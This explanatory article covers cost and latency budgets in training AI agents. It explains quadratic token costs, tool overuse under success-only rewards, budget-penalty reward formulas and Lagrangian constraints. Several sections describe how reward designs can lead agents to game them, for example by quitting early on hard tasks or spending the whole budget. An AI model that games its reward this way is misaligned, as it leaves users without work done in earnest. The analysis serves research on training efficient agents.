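# Cost and latency budgets in the training of AI agents, and escalation when an agent is uncertain

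## What does an agent spend, and why does it spend too much?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, until it gives an answer or something stops it. Most of its actions are tool calls, which are requests to something outside the model, such as a search engine, a program or an API (an interface that lets one piece of software use another). Companies use agents to repair code, research questions on the web and reconcile accounts. The money and time an agent spends depend on the actions it takes. Researchers try to limit both by including them in the reward used to train the agent, so that it learns to solve tasks within a budget. They also work on escalation, in which an agent stops, or hands the decision to a person, when continuing is no longer worth the money, time or risk. Researchers pursue both approaches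 because agents trained only to succeed have been found to spend much more than their tasks require.

### The loop and its costs

One pass of the loop is a turn. The model reads everything that has happened so far and writes some text, which may contain a tool call. The software around the model then runs the call and adds the result to the history. Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers charge by the token. In their survey *Toward Efficient Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) approximate the cost of a plain language model as the price per token times the number of tokens it generates. For an agent, they add terms for tools, memory and retries.

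For most purposes three quantities matter: tokens, tool calls and elapsed time. Each can change without the others. Providers charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. Tool calls can carry separate fees, and a query to a commercial database may cost more than all the tokens around it. Elapsed time depends on how many turns must follow one another and on how slow each tool is. A program that runs for twenty minutes may return one line of text, which adds almost nothing to the token bill. Two searches launched together incur the same fees as two in succession, but the user waits about half as long.

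*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared several kinds of programming work and found that an agentic coding task used, on average, about 3,500 times as many tokens as a reasoning task answered in a single round. Most of the cost came from input tokens, the text the model reads. Token use also varied between runs on the same problem, especially on expensive problems. The size of this variation is less clear. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which two identical runs could differ by a factor of 30, but its own reruns of coding tasks differed by a factor of only 1.34. The factor of 30 shows what is possible, but 1.34 looks closer to the usual variation, which rewriting the task description did not reduce.

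### Why the cost compounds

A language model retains nothing between turns, so the software resends the whole history at every turn and the model processes it again.

Suppose that the instructions and the question take up 1,000 tokens, and that each tool call with its result adds 2,000. The model reads 1,000 tokens on the first turn, 3,000 on the second, 5,000 on the third, and 19,000 on the tenth, when it answers. The total is

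1,000 + 3,000 + 5,000 + … + 19,000 = 100,000 tokens,

for a history that is only 19,000 tokens long. A run of twenty turns comes to 400,000, so twice the turns means four times the reading. (Yang and colleagues write of "exponentially more resources"; the growth is in fact quadratic, which is steep enough.) It also matters when a call takes place. In the ten-turn run the model reads the result of the first call nine times and the result of the last call once, so a pointless search at the outset costs nine times as much as the same search just before the answer.

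Measured runs resemble the invented one. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5, a family of open models, on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web search, reading files and running code. The nine-billion-parameter version averaged 9.1 turns and 8.26 tool calls per question. The tools returned 13,100 tokens and the model wrote 1,910, but over the whole run it processed 104,400 tokens of context, about 55 for every token it wrote. After the model was trained to make 59% fewer calls, it processed 67% less context, as one would expect if each call adds to the context that later turns have to process.

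Providers reduce the effect with prompt caching. The server stores its work on the unchanged part of the history, so it processes only the new text on the next turn. InfoQ (2026), quoting OpenAI on its coding agent Codex, reports that the data sent over a conversation grows quadratically and that caching makes the model's work linear. Caching can cut input costs by up to 90%, according to *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (2026), a personal blog post. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the ten-turn run above shrinks from 100,000 tokens to the equivalent of 27,100, and the twenty-turn run from 400,000 to 75,100. Doubling the turns still nearly triples the input bill. The discount also requires the history to begin with exactly the same text each time. InfoQ mentions a Codex bug that caused cache misses by listing the available tools in an inconsistent order.

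### What a reward for success leaves out

Caching makes each unnecessary turn cheaper. Agents take so many of these turns partly because of how developers train them.

In reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt, from first turn to last, is a rollout. Where the answers are checkable, the simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lone score is hard to interpret, though, since a success on an easy task means less than a success on a hard one. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), therefore has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other. The result of that comparison is the group-relative advantage: a rollout's reward minus the average of its group, divided by the group's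 standard deviation. If two of four rollouts succeed, the average is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, and the advantages are

success: (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1; failure: (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

Training then reinforces what the model wrote in the rollouts that scored +1 and suppresses what it wrote in the others.

This calculation doesn't include the number of tool calls. If one success took three calls and the other took fifteen, both get +1, and training reinforces the twelve extra calls along with the useful ones. Ye and colleagues recorded runs of these lengths on one GAIA question. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model found the right trial with its first search and fetched the page with its second call. Seven of the next nine calls repeated searches for the same trial identifier. The model then ran Python three times to find the right field in a single response, and used fifteen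 calls in all. A version trained for efficiency also answered correctly, after three calls.

This shows that extra calls are free, but not yet that their number should rise. For that step Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, offer a short derivation. Let a correct answer be worth R, let ΔC be the additional cost of using a tool instead of answering from memory, and let λ be the weight that the reward gives to cost. A model that maximises its expected reward will use the tool whenever

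ΔP > (λ / R) × ΔC,

where ΔP is the amount by which the tool raises the probability of a correct answer. With R at 1 and a price of 0.05 for a call, the call has to improve the odds by more than five percentage points. When the reward ignores cost, λ is zero, the right-hand side vanishes, and any improvement is enough; Zeng and colleagues give the example of one in ten thousand. In that situation, they conclude, "overuse is rational".

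The derivation accounts for calls that help a little. It explains less about calls that don't help at all, such as a seventh search for the same identifier. When ΔP and the penalty per call are both zero, such a call doesn't change the reward, so the reward doesn't determine how many of them the model makes. They may persist because training gives the model no reason to drop them.

Zeng and colleagues also tracked tool use during training. They gave Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters only a Python interpreter and allowed at most sixteen turns with tool calls. The models were rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems. On validation problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong school pupils, the 7-billion model went from 2.2 tool-call turns per problem to 6.8. The smallest model's tool use rose fastest. To estimate an upper bound on the number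 of useful calls, the researchers had each model attempt every problem 1,024 times before reinforcement learning began. They took the largest number of calls used in a correct answer to each problem and averaged these numbers across the problems. The trained models consistently exceeded this bound.

The bound is generous in one respect, because it is set by the correct attempt that used the most calls. But it comes from the weaker model before training, and a model that has learned to solve harder problems may benefit from more calls. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 10.4% to 40.0%. Exceeding the bound therefore suggests that the trained model makes unnecessary calls, but doesn't prove it.

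A second experiment gives better evidence of cause. Zeng and colleagues continued training the same models with a reward that subtracted 0.05 for each tool call in a correct answer. Over three sets of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 5.1 tool-call turns to 1.7. Its average accuracy fell by 1.1 points, though on the 2024 AIME problems it fell from 40.0% to 35.8%. The 32-billion-parameter model fell from 2.8 turns to 1.1 and gained slightly in accuracy. The penalty removed more than half of the calls with little loss of accuracy, so most of them had been unnecessary, and the models had kept making them because the earlier reward did not penalize them. The experiment covered only mathematics with a Python interpreter, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. A search agent often needs facts it cannot work out by reasoning, so the share of unnecessary calls could well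 be smaller for search.

Models overuse tools even without this kind of training, so the lack of a penalty for tool calls doesn't fully explain the overuse. On easy questions from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, general-purpose open models averaged 0.86 tool calls per question, although they could solve most of the problems without tools. Models trained with reinforcement learning to use tools averaged 1.42. The two groups contain different models, so training may not account for all of the difference. Zeng and colleagues attribute part of the overuse to models' inaccurate estimates of their own knowledge. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls even on questions that it answered correctly more than 90% of the time without any tool.

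They also report that access to tools lowered accuracy on easy questions, by 3.3 points on average in the models trained with tools and by 14.5 in the general-purpose open models. Some of that drop is probably an artefact, because they seem to have used the same eight attempts without tools both to pick the easy questions and to set the baseline. Scores selected for being high tend to fall when measured again, even if nothing else changes.

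### What the waste consists of

A count of calls doesn't show which ones were unnecessary. Ye and colleagues had a model, Qwen3.8-27B, examine every call in 221 GAIA runs, which they had collected from the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 before training either. Qwen3.8-27B marked a call as removable if deleting it or merging it into a neighbouring call would not break the chain of evidence for the answer. It found at least one removable call in 183 runs (82.8%), and those runs averaged 5.7 removable calls. Overall, 68.0% of calls were removable. The smaller model made removable calls in 85.7% of its runs and the larger in 80.2%, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign that the fault lies in the training objective more than in any one model's competence. Two sizes of one model family are weak evidence for that conclusion, although it agrees with what Zeng and colleagues found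 in mathematics.

Grouped by what it does to a run, the waste takes three forms. A single run can show more than one of them.

| Form of waste | What happens | Share of the 183 wasteful runs | Wrong answers among those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that add nothing | The agent follows an irrelevant lead, confirms a fact it already has, or splits one request into several | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeated calls | The agent makes nearly the same call again and gets nearly the same result | 63.4% | 68.1% |
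| Evidence gaps | A useful clue appears in a result, the agent does not follow it up, and it searches elsewhere | 41.5% | 73.7% |

The most common form of wasted effort, checking a fact twice, is the least harmful, because the agent has usually found the fact by then. An agent that repeats itself or overlooks a clue has usually gone wrong. These are associations, and the difficulty of the question may well explain them, since hard questions lead to both more floundering and more wrong answers.

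One run of the 9-billion-parameter model shows all three forms together. To answer the question, the agent needed a World Bank table with figures for each country and year. A link to the table appeared in the search results at six steps, from the first to the nineteenth, but the agent never opened it. Five of its twenty calls advanced the task, and it reached the call limit without answering.

The share of calls that a well-trained agent could have avoided must be lower than 68.0%. A search that finds nothing looks removable in hindsight, but the agent could not have known the result beforehand, and some fruitless searches are unavoidable. The judgment is more reliable for repeated calls. In a larger set of 7,964 labelled calls, a mechanical test for near-duplicates flagged 1,307, and the judging model had marked 99.8% of these as removable.

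The longest runs use a disproportionate share of the calls. Ye and colleagues cut every run off at twenty calls, and 15.6% of the untrained 9-billion-parameter model's runs reached that cap. Almost all of these ended in a wrong answer. Averaged over all questions, the capped runs accounted for 3.11 of the 8.26 calls per question, or about 38%. Many of them were stuck repeating themselves. In 17.6% of all the model's runs, capped or not, at least the last three calls were near-copies of earlier ones. A reward for correctness alone doesn't teach an agent to fail early, because a wrong answer after twenty calls scores the same as a wrong answer after two.

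### Runs that do not stop

A research experiment cuts such runs off, but a deployed agent without a limit can go on repeating itself for hours or days. The total cost grows with the square of the number of turns while the history keeps growing. Once the history fills the model's context window, the software has to shorten it, and every later turn costs roughly the same large amount.

Users of Google's models described the simplest case in a thread titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro* on the company's developer forum. One user's agent kept calling a tool after the call had succeeded, in some cases for 37 hours, and 83 requests in a single day cost him more than £400. Another user's shopping assistant put a product in the basket, received confirmation, and immediately made the same call again. It continued even after he had the tool return an error message stating that multiple calls with the same arguments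 were not allowed. These are customers' complaints, and nobody in the thread established the cause. One reply pointed out that an application that fails to keep the conversation history properly can produce a loop that appears to come from the model.

An agent can also repeat itself over a longer stretch of work. In his column *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of Semafor, describes his own experience. He asked Codex to revive an ambitious project on a computer at home, then travelled in Europe for two weeks with a poor connection. The agent reviewed the same data over and over. His account was topped up automatically by $5 at a time, on some days more than twenty times, and OpenAI charged him just under $500 in total. The only explanation he got, that the agent had taken its prompt "too literally", came from Codex itself, and a model's account of its own failure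 is weak evidence.

When several agents work together, they can get stuck in a loop of messages. One asks for clarification, the other replies with further instructions, the first asks for confirmation, and each message looks like legitimate work to the agent that receives it. The best-known example is a loop in late 2025 that supposedly cost $47,000, but the story remains unverified. The weekly bills in Anhaia's retelling, *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, add up to only $25,658. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* traces the story to a company that was developing a product to guard against such failures.

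A better-sourced case comes from the security firm Mandiant. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports that an accounting agent fell into a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. The charges came to about $50,000, or a little over $3 a call, and the loop disrupted live business transactions. No attacker was involved. Churchill (2026), in the company blog post *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds that the agent had met a corrupted empty value in a ledger, that its tool for formatting the record failed, and that it repeatedly tried to force a correction. On that account, the agent was stuck in a retry loop. At more than four calls a second, it had spent the money before anyone was likely to look.

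## How is a cost written into a reward?

The simplest way to penalize tool calls is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each one, as Zeng and colleagues did with 0.05 per call. A designer who knows roughly what a task should require can instead set an episode budget, which is an allowance of calls, tokens, turns or time for the whole task. The reward then depends on how the agent's usage compares with that budget. Researchers have used many formulas for this comparison. The formulas look alike, but they reinforce different rollouts, and some reinforce rollouts in which the agent gave up.

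*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) puts ten such formulas into one notation to compare them. R is 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the agent's spending divided by its budget. An agent that makes 14 calls on a budget of 10 has c = 1.4, and any value above 1 means it has gone over budget. Because c is a ratio, the same formula works for calls, tokens or turns. A given overrun also raises c more when the budget is tight. Four calls too many raise it by 0.4 on a budget of 10, but only by 0.1 on a budget of 40.

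Lamb and colleagues change the budget from one rollout group to the next. If the agent couldn't see the budget, two identical runs could earn different rewards, so the software states the total at the start and reports how much is left after every turn. This follows the theory of budgeted decision processes, which treats the remaining budget as part of the situation in which the agent chooses its next action.

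### The main formulas

Suppose the budget is 10 calls and the agent attempts one task four times. It succeeds with 6 calls, succeeds with 14, fails after 4 and fails after 14. The table gives the reward for each attempt, using Lamb and colleagues' names for the formulas. In it, clip(x, 0, 1) limits x to the range from 0 to 1, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at zero.

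| Form | Reward | Success, 6 calls | Success, 14 calls | Failure, 4 calls | Failure, 14 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncation | R, with the run stopped at the budget | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Linear-Mag | R − 0.5 × clip(c − 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
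| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, c/2) | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2 × max(0, c − 1)) | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(c − 1)) | 0.69 | 0.31 | −0.23 | −0.69 |
| Exp-Mag | R × e^(−2 × max(0, c − 1)) | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Truncation and Gate give these four attempts the same rewards, but the agent learns from different text. Under truncation, the software stops the run before any action that would exceed the budget. The attempt that would have succeeded in 14 calls therefore ends unsolved at the tenth call, and training never includes what the agent would have done next. Because the software keeps every training run within budget, Lamb and colleagues point out that compliance during training is no evidence that the agent has learned to stop. Under Gate, the run continues and then scores zero. If another attempt in the group succeeded within budget, training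 also suppresses what the agent wrote after the tenth call. Gate uses more computing time because it runs those extra turns.

A designer can also give partial credit for a solution that took too long. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, gives a reward of 0.5 to an attempt that solves the task but hits a limit on turns, time or tokens. The cutoff can also be combined with a gradual penalty. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a rollout that exhausts its budget gets no reward for correctness, and a linear length penalty also applies.

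Gate gives the agent no reason to use three calls instead of nine, since both are within the budget. Linear-Cost does give it a reason, because the penalty starts with the first call. Lamb and colleagues take this form of penalty from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report of a large open model. With a budget of 10, each call lowers the reward by 0.05, the same amount that Zeng and colleagues chose. The penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at the twentieth call, and further calls add nothing to it.

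Linear-Mag subtracts nothing for calls within the budget of ten, then subtracts the same 0.05 for each call from the eleventh to the twentieth. It adapts a penalty from DAPO, a method for training models on long mathematical reasoning. DAPO's penalty begins at a soft token limit and reaches its maximum at a hard one. Lamb and colleagues set the soft limit at the budget and the hard limit at twice the budget. The factor of 0.5 keeps the ratio DAPO uses between the maximum penalty and the gap between success and failure. DAPO scores a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, a difference of 2, and subtracts at most 1 for length. When success and failure differ by only 1, the matching penalty is at most 0.5.

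The sigmoid forms replace these straight lines with curves. Sigmoid-Gate lowers the reward only when the agent exceeds the budget, and its penalty approaches 1 without reaching it. Sigmoid also lowers the reward within the budget and is steepest at the budget, so saving a call there raises the reward more than saving one far below or far above it. Exp-Mag shrinks the reward for a success as the overrun grows, but every failure still receives zero.

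### From rewards to advantages

Training uses the group-relative advantage, which Lamb and colleagues compute as the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. Under Gate, the four rewards average 0.25, so the 6-call success has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each of the others has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The same subtraction gives the other rows.

| Form | Success, 6 calls | Success, 14 calls | Failure, 4 calls | Failure, 14 calls |
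|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Gate | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gate-Neg | +1.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Linear-Mag | +0.60 | +0.40 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Linear-Cost | +0.675 | +0.275 | −0.225 | −0.725 |

Gate suppresses the 14-call success as much as the failures. Linear-Mag and Linear-Cost still reinforce it, though less than the 6-call success. This difference matters most early in training or on a tight budget, when the agent may know how to solve a task but not how to solve it in few calls. A gradual penalty lets the agent keep the working method and shorten it later.

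Gate-Neg gives the 4-call failure a positive advantage, so training makes the agent's choices in that attempt more likely. The failure scored 0, but two of the other three attempts scored −1 and pulled the group's average down to −0.25. Gate-Neg reinforces failures within budget whenever overspent attempts outnumber successes within budget, because those failures score 0 while the group's average is negative.

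An agent deciding whether to continue faces the same comparison. Stopping scores 0, succeeding within the budget scores 1, and overspending scores -1, so the agent should stop whenever it is more likely to overspend than to succeed within the budget. An agent with a budget of ten calls can avoid the risk of overspending by counting its calls and stopping after the tenth. An agent with a token budget can't know exactly how long its next turn will be, so it has a reason to stop well before the limit. Stopping early may be acceptable where an overrun does real damage, and Lamb and colleagues found that Gate-Neg generally kept agents within budget most reliably, though with some loss of success.

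The advantages in the table also understate the effect of compliant failures in Lamb and colleagues' training runs. Before each update, they discard some of the text with negative advantages so that it makes up at most a quarter of the batch. Text with positive advantages, including text from compliant failures, then carries relatively more weight.

### When giving up pays

Hard tasks produce groups without a single success. Suppose that the agent fails four times on a budget of 10, after 2, 6, 14 and 18 calls. Linear-Cost gives rewards of −0.1, −0.3, −0.7 and −0.9, which average −0.5, so the advantages are

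2 calls: +0.4; 6 calls: +0.2; 14 calls: −0.2; 18 calls: −0.4.

Training reinforces the attempt in which the agent gave up soonest. Under Gate, by contrast, all four attempts score zero, so their advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the model. Lamb and colleagues drop such groups before the update. An agent trained with Gate therefore learns nothing from tasks it never solves within budget, including how to give up on them sooner.

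Dividing by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, makes the problem worse. The standard deviation of the four Linear-Cost rewards is about 0.32, so the 2-call failure's advantage grows from +0.4 to about +1.26. That exceeds the +1 that a success earns in a group where half the attempts succeed and the reward ignores cost. Making the penalty a hundred times smaller wouldn't help, because both the gaps between rewards and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, leaving the advantage at about +1.26. When every attempt in a group fails, scaling the penalty down therefore has no effect on the advantages.

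Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, describe this as a "perverse incentive": a model can avoid an over-budget penalty by stopping early on questions it hasn't solved. They trained a controller that steers another model's reasoning within a token budget, and their reward also penalises wrong answers that leave budget unused. In the notation used here, it is

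correct: 1 − α × max(0, c − 1); wrong: −α × |1 − c|,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. They ignore deviations of up to 10% from the budget. With α at 0.5, the four failures after 2, 6, 14 and 18 calls score −0.4, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.4. Giving up after two calls is now as bad as running to eighteen. But the best way to fail under this reward is to spend the whole budget, even on a question that the model has no chance of answering. The formula removes the incentive to quit early by adding an incentive to keep going, which is also undesirable if some tasks are hopeless.

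Whether an agent should give up depends on its chance of success. Suppose it has used five of its ten calls and needs five more to have any chance. Linear-Cost subtracts 0.25 for those calls, so continuing raises the expected reward only if the chance of success exceeds 25%. Under Gate, any chance of success is enough to justify continuing. If a call really costs a twentieth of what a solved task is worth, an agent with a 20% chance should stop, and Gate makes it too persistent.

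Because training uses the model's current chance of success, a half-trained agent that solves a hard task one time in ten may learn to stop attempting it, even if further training would have raised that rate to one in two. Once it stops trying, it produces no successes to learn from.

### Multiplying instead of subtracting

A designer can rule out this kind of reinforcement by giving every failure the same reward of zero and every success a reward above zero. The group's average is then never negative, so no failure has a positive advantage. Exp-Mag has this property because it multiplies R by a factor that depends on cost, which leaves the reward at zero when R is 0.

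*One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), on search agents, contains perhaps the simplest such product. One component of its reward is

R × (1 − c),

that is, success multiplied by the share of the budget that the agent has left. The 6-call success scores 0.4 and a failure scores 0. The formula works only if something stops the run at the budget, since a success with 14 calls would score −0.4, less than any failure. A second factor compares each correct attempt with the cheapest correct attempt in the group, and the full reward adds separate terms for accuracy, format and length.

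Ye and colleagues chose multiplication for a related reason. They wanted every success to outrank every failure, and they note that subtracting a penalty for each step doesn't guarantee this. With an uncapped penalty of 0.05 per call, a success after 25 calls scores −0.25, while a failure with no calls scores 0. Most of the subtractive formulas above avoid this reversal because their penalties never exceed 1. Such a cap keeps successes ranked above failures, but it doesn't help in a group where every attempt fails.

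Multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks as cost rises causes problems when the reward can be negative. If a harmful result scores −1 and a high cost multiplies it by 0.5, the agent improves its score to −0.5 by using more resources. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains a tutoring model whose reward can fall below zero, and avoids this problem by applying the efficiency factor only to positive rewards. It multiplies two factors to get this one: one for the text the student sees, with an allowance of 150 tokens per turn, and one for the model's private reasoning, with an allowance of 512. With a single joint allowance, the model could reason less and write more to the student without any extra penalty.

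*FrogNano* restricts its penalty to successes by subtraction. A finished, correct attempt of n tokens earns 1 up to an allowance of N tokens and

1 − α × ln(n/N)

beyond it. Because the penalty is logarithmic, going from one allowance to two costs as much as going from two to four. Failures score zero regardless of length, so the penalty ranks solutions by cost without discouraging unsuccessful exploration.

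The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) gives some experimental support for such a restriction. Under one reward design, a query-generating recommendation model gradually stopped writing out any reasoning. Its developers fixed the incentive by discouraging length only in outputs that were good enough and exceeded a fixed budget. The reasoning was very short, with a median of 42 tokens that a later version reduced to 24, so the result may not carry over to long agent runs.

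A penalty that applies only to successful runs does not directly discourage long failed runs, which accounted for a large share of the calls that Ye and colleagues counted. The agent may still waste fewer calls on failed runs if it learns more efficient habits from its successes.

### From a penalty to a limit

All these formulas fix the strength of the penalty before training, when its effect is hard to predict. The penalised reward is also hard to interpret, because an agent can raise it by solving more tasks or by avoiding penalties. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes one model trained for knowledge work that was penalised for faults such as repeated calls. Its penalised reward rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, while its task score rose from 69.3% to 80.3%, so about half of the gain in reward came from avoiding penalties.

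A designer can instead state the limit and let training find the penalty. In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent chooses actions step by step, collects rewards and costs, and has to earn as much reward as possible without letting its cost exceed a limit. Write C for the cost of a run, d for the limit and E for the average over tasks and attempts. The problem is to

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

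The standard method, Lagrangian relaxation, replaces the limit with a price λ, the multiplier, on every unit by which average cost exceeds it:

L = E[R] − λ × (E[C] − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Both averages cover the same runs, so they can be combined:

L = E[R − λC] + λd.

The last term doesn't depend on what the agent does. For a given λ, maximising L therefore amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning in which each run earns R − λC. This is the familiar reward with a penalty subtracted, except that λ can now change during training. After each batch, the software raises λ if average cost was above d and lowers it if cost was below d, but never takes it below zero:

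new λ = max(0, λ + β × (measured cost − d)),

where β sets the size of the adjustment. If λ settles at a positive value, the average cost must equal the limit. If λ settles at zero, the limit wasn't binding.

The mathematics predates language models. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman (1998) studied the Lagrangian approach, which replaces a limit on total expected cost with a penalty for each unit of cost. From it he derived a linear program that is the dual of one already known to yield the optimal policies, and he found no gap between the two. In that setting, a designer loses nothing by using penalties instead of limits. His results concern exact optimisation under stated conditions, which is very different from training a neural network on small batches of runs.

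*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) examines problems with the multiplier in practice, using simulated robots that had to limit hazardous events. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising while cost exceeds the limit and stays high after cost falls below it. Cost then drops further than necessary, the multiplier gradually declines, and cost climbs again. In one task, both oscillated throughout training. Control engineers see the same behaviour in controllers that respond only to accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues borrowed their remedy, adding terms for the violation's current size and rate of change, which damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

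### Averages, rates and separate budgets

A limit on average cost suits a company that pays the total bill, but it is less useful to a person whose run will be cut off at ten calls. An agent that makes 5 calls on two thirds of its tasks and 20 on the rest averages 10, yet a third of its runs take twice the allowance. Such mixed behaviour can be optimal. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that an optimal policy may choose at random between actions, and that with M limits it needs at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. With a single limit, an agent might choose at random between an action that uses few calls and one that uses many at one point, and behave predictably everywhere else.

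Lamb and colleagues therefore limit how often the agent overspends. At each budget b, the share of runs with c above 1 must be at most δ, which they set at 5%. The mathematics barely changes, because this share is also an average, of a cost that equals 1 when the agent overspends and 0 when it doesn't.

Each budget has its own limit on how often the agent may overspend, because a single limit across all budgets could be met even if the overspending fell entirely on users with the smallest budget. Lamb and colleagues train with six budgets, drawn equally often. Under a single limit of 5% across all runs, an agent could overspend in 30% of the runs with the tightest budget and in none of the others, since 30% divided by six is 5%.

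With a separate multiplier λ_b for each budget, the Lagrangian is

L = E[R] − Σ λ_b × (share of runs over budget at b − δ),

where Σ denotes the sum over all budgets. To turn it into a reward for individual runs, let p(b) be the probability that training draws budget b. Runs with that budget make up a share p(b) of the total, so a charge of λ_b / p(b) on each one that overspends reproduces the penalty in L. Writing Λ_b for this charge, the reward is

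R if c ≤ 1, otherwise R − Λ_b.

Lamb and colleagues call this form Rate. With six equally likely budgets, Λ_b is six times λ_b. They cap Λ_b at 1 so that an overspent success never scores below a failure within budget. When Λ_b is at the cap, the four rollouts of the first example score 1, 0, 0 and −1. Their average is zero, so the 4-call failure that Gate-Neg reinforced now has an advantage of zero. However, the cap means that the 5% limit on overspending may not be met, because the charge can't rise above 1 even if 1 isn't enough.

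The charge also rises much faster than it falls. For the nine-billion-parameter model, each update that includes a given budget changes Λ_b by 0.06 times the difference between the measured overspending rate and 5%. If 45% of runs overspend, Λ_b rises by 0.024 per update and reaches the cap after about 42 such updates. If overspending then stops completely, Λ_b falls by only 0.003 per update. Training lasts 120 updates, so a charge that rose too high would stay high almost to the end. Stooke and colleagues' concern about overshoot applies here too, although the low permitted overspending rate makes a long period of excessive caution more likely than regular oscillation.

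Rate has another weakness when every run in a group goes over budget. Each run gets the same penalty, so subtracting the group's average cancels it, however large it is. If all the runs also fail, every advantage is zero. This can easily happen early in training at the tightest budgets, where the agent has most to learn about spending less.

Lamb and colleagues' remedy, Dual, also subtracts the Linear-Mag penalty and caps each of the two penalties at 0.5. If four attempts fail after 12, 14, 16 and 18 calls on a budget of 10, the Rate penalty cancels, but the Linear-Mag penalties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 remain and give advantages of +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. Training again reinforces the failure with the fewest calls, which is probably helpful here because the agent has to get below ten calls before any success can count as within budget. The signal disappears if all four attempts use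 more than twenty calls, because each then receives the maximum Linear-Mag penalty.

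## What happens when tokens are penalised?

Researchers first penalised tokens in models that answer in a single turn, without tools. These models write out their reasoning, often thousands of tokens long, before answering. In early 2025 several groups saw this reasoning lengthen during reinforcement learning, though accuracy did not always improve. The penalties that developers now use on agents derive from these groups' remedies.

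### Penalties for single answers

The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, described an early length reward in *Kimi k1.5* (2025). It compares the answers to a problem with one another. Each answer receives a score of

0.5 − (its length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length).

The formula adds this score to the reward for a correct answer. For a wrong answer, it adds the score only when the score is negative. If the answers to a problem run from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, the reward for a correct answer rises by 0.5 at 2,000 tokens, stays the same at 6,000, and falls by 0.5 at 10,000. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gains nothing, so the formula does not reward the model for failing quickly.

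Each answer's length is judged against the others in its group, so nobody has to choose a budget. The drawback is that the penalty keeps favouring shorter answers, however short they already are. If the answers range from 900 to 1,000 tokens, the shortest correct one still scores a full point more than the longest, though it is only 100 tokens shorter. The penalty also slowed learning at the start, so the Kimi Team first trained without it. For the next model, they set a token limit for each sample based on the type of task, according to a summary of *Kimi K2*.

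DAPO's soft penalty, which Lamb and colleagues adapted as Linear-Mag, was instead meant to keep the length limit from discouraging good reasoning. Training has to cut answers off somewhere, and a sound argument cut off a few lines before its end scores as a failure, so the model learns to avoid reasoning that was good. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied no length penalty up to 16,384 tokens, then increased it linearly up to the hard limit of 20,480. Adding this penalty raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 38% to 41%. The method made training less noisy without encouraging brevity, since an answer of 15,000 tokens scored the same as one of 5,000.

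*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) lets the user set the length of the model's reasoning. Each training prompt included a request to think for a given number of tokens, drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward fell by 0.0003 for each token over or under that number, so a correct answer 1,000 tokens off target scored 0.7. The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model came within about 3% of the requested length on mathematics problems, and accuracy rose with the length requested. A model that has to hit an exact length must pad easy answers. A second version treated the number as a maximum and gave no reward to wrong answers.

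L1 showed that one model can learn to work within many different token budgets, which makes it the closest forerunner of today's effort settings. But customers seldom know how much thinking a problem needs, so it is awkward to ask them for an exact number of tokens. Developers now mostly offer a few named levels instead.

### A reason for long answers that had nothing to do with thinking

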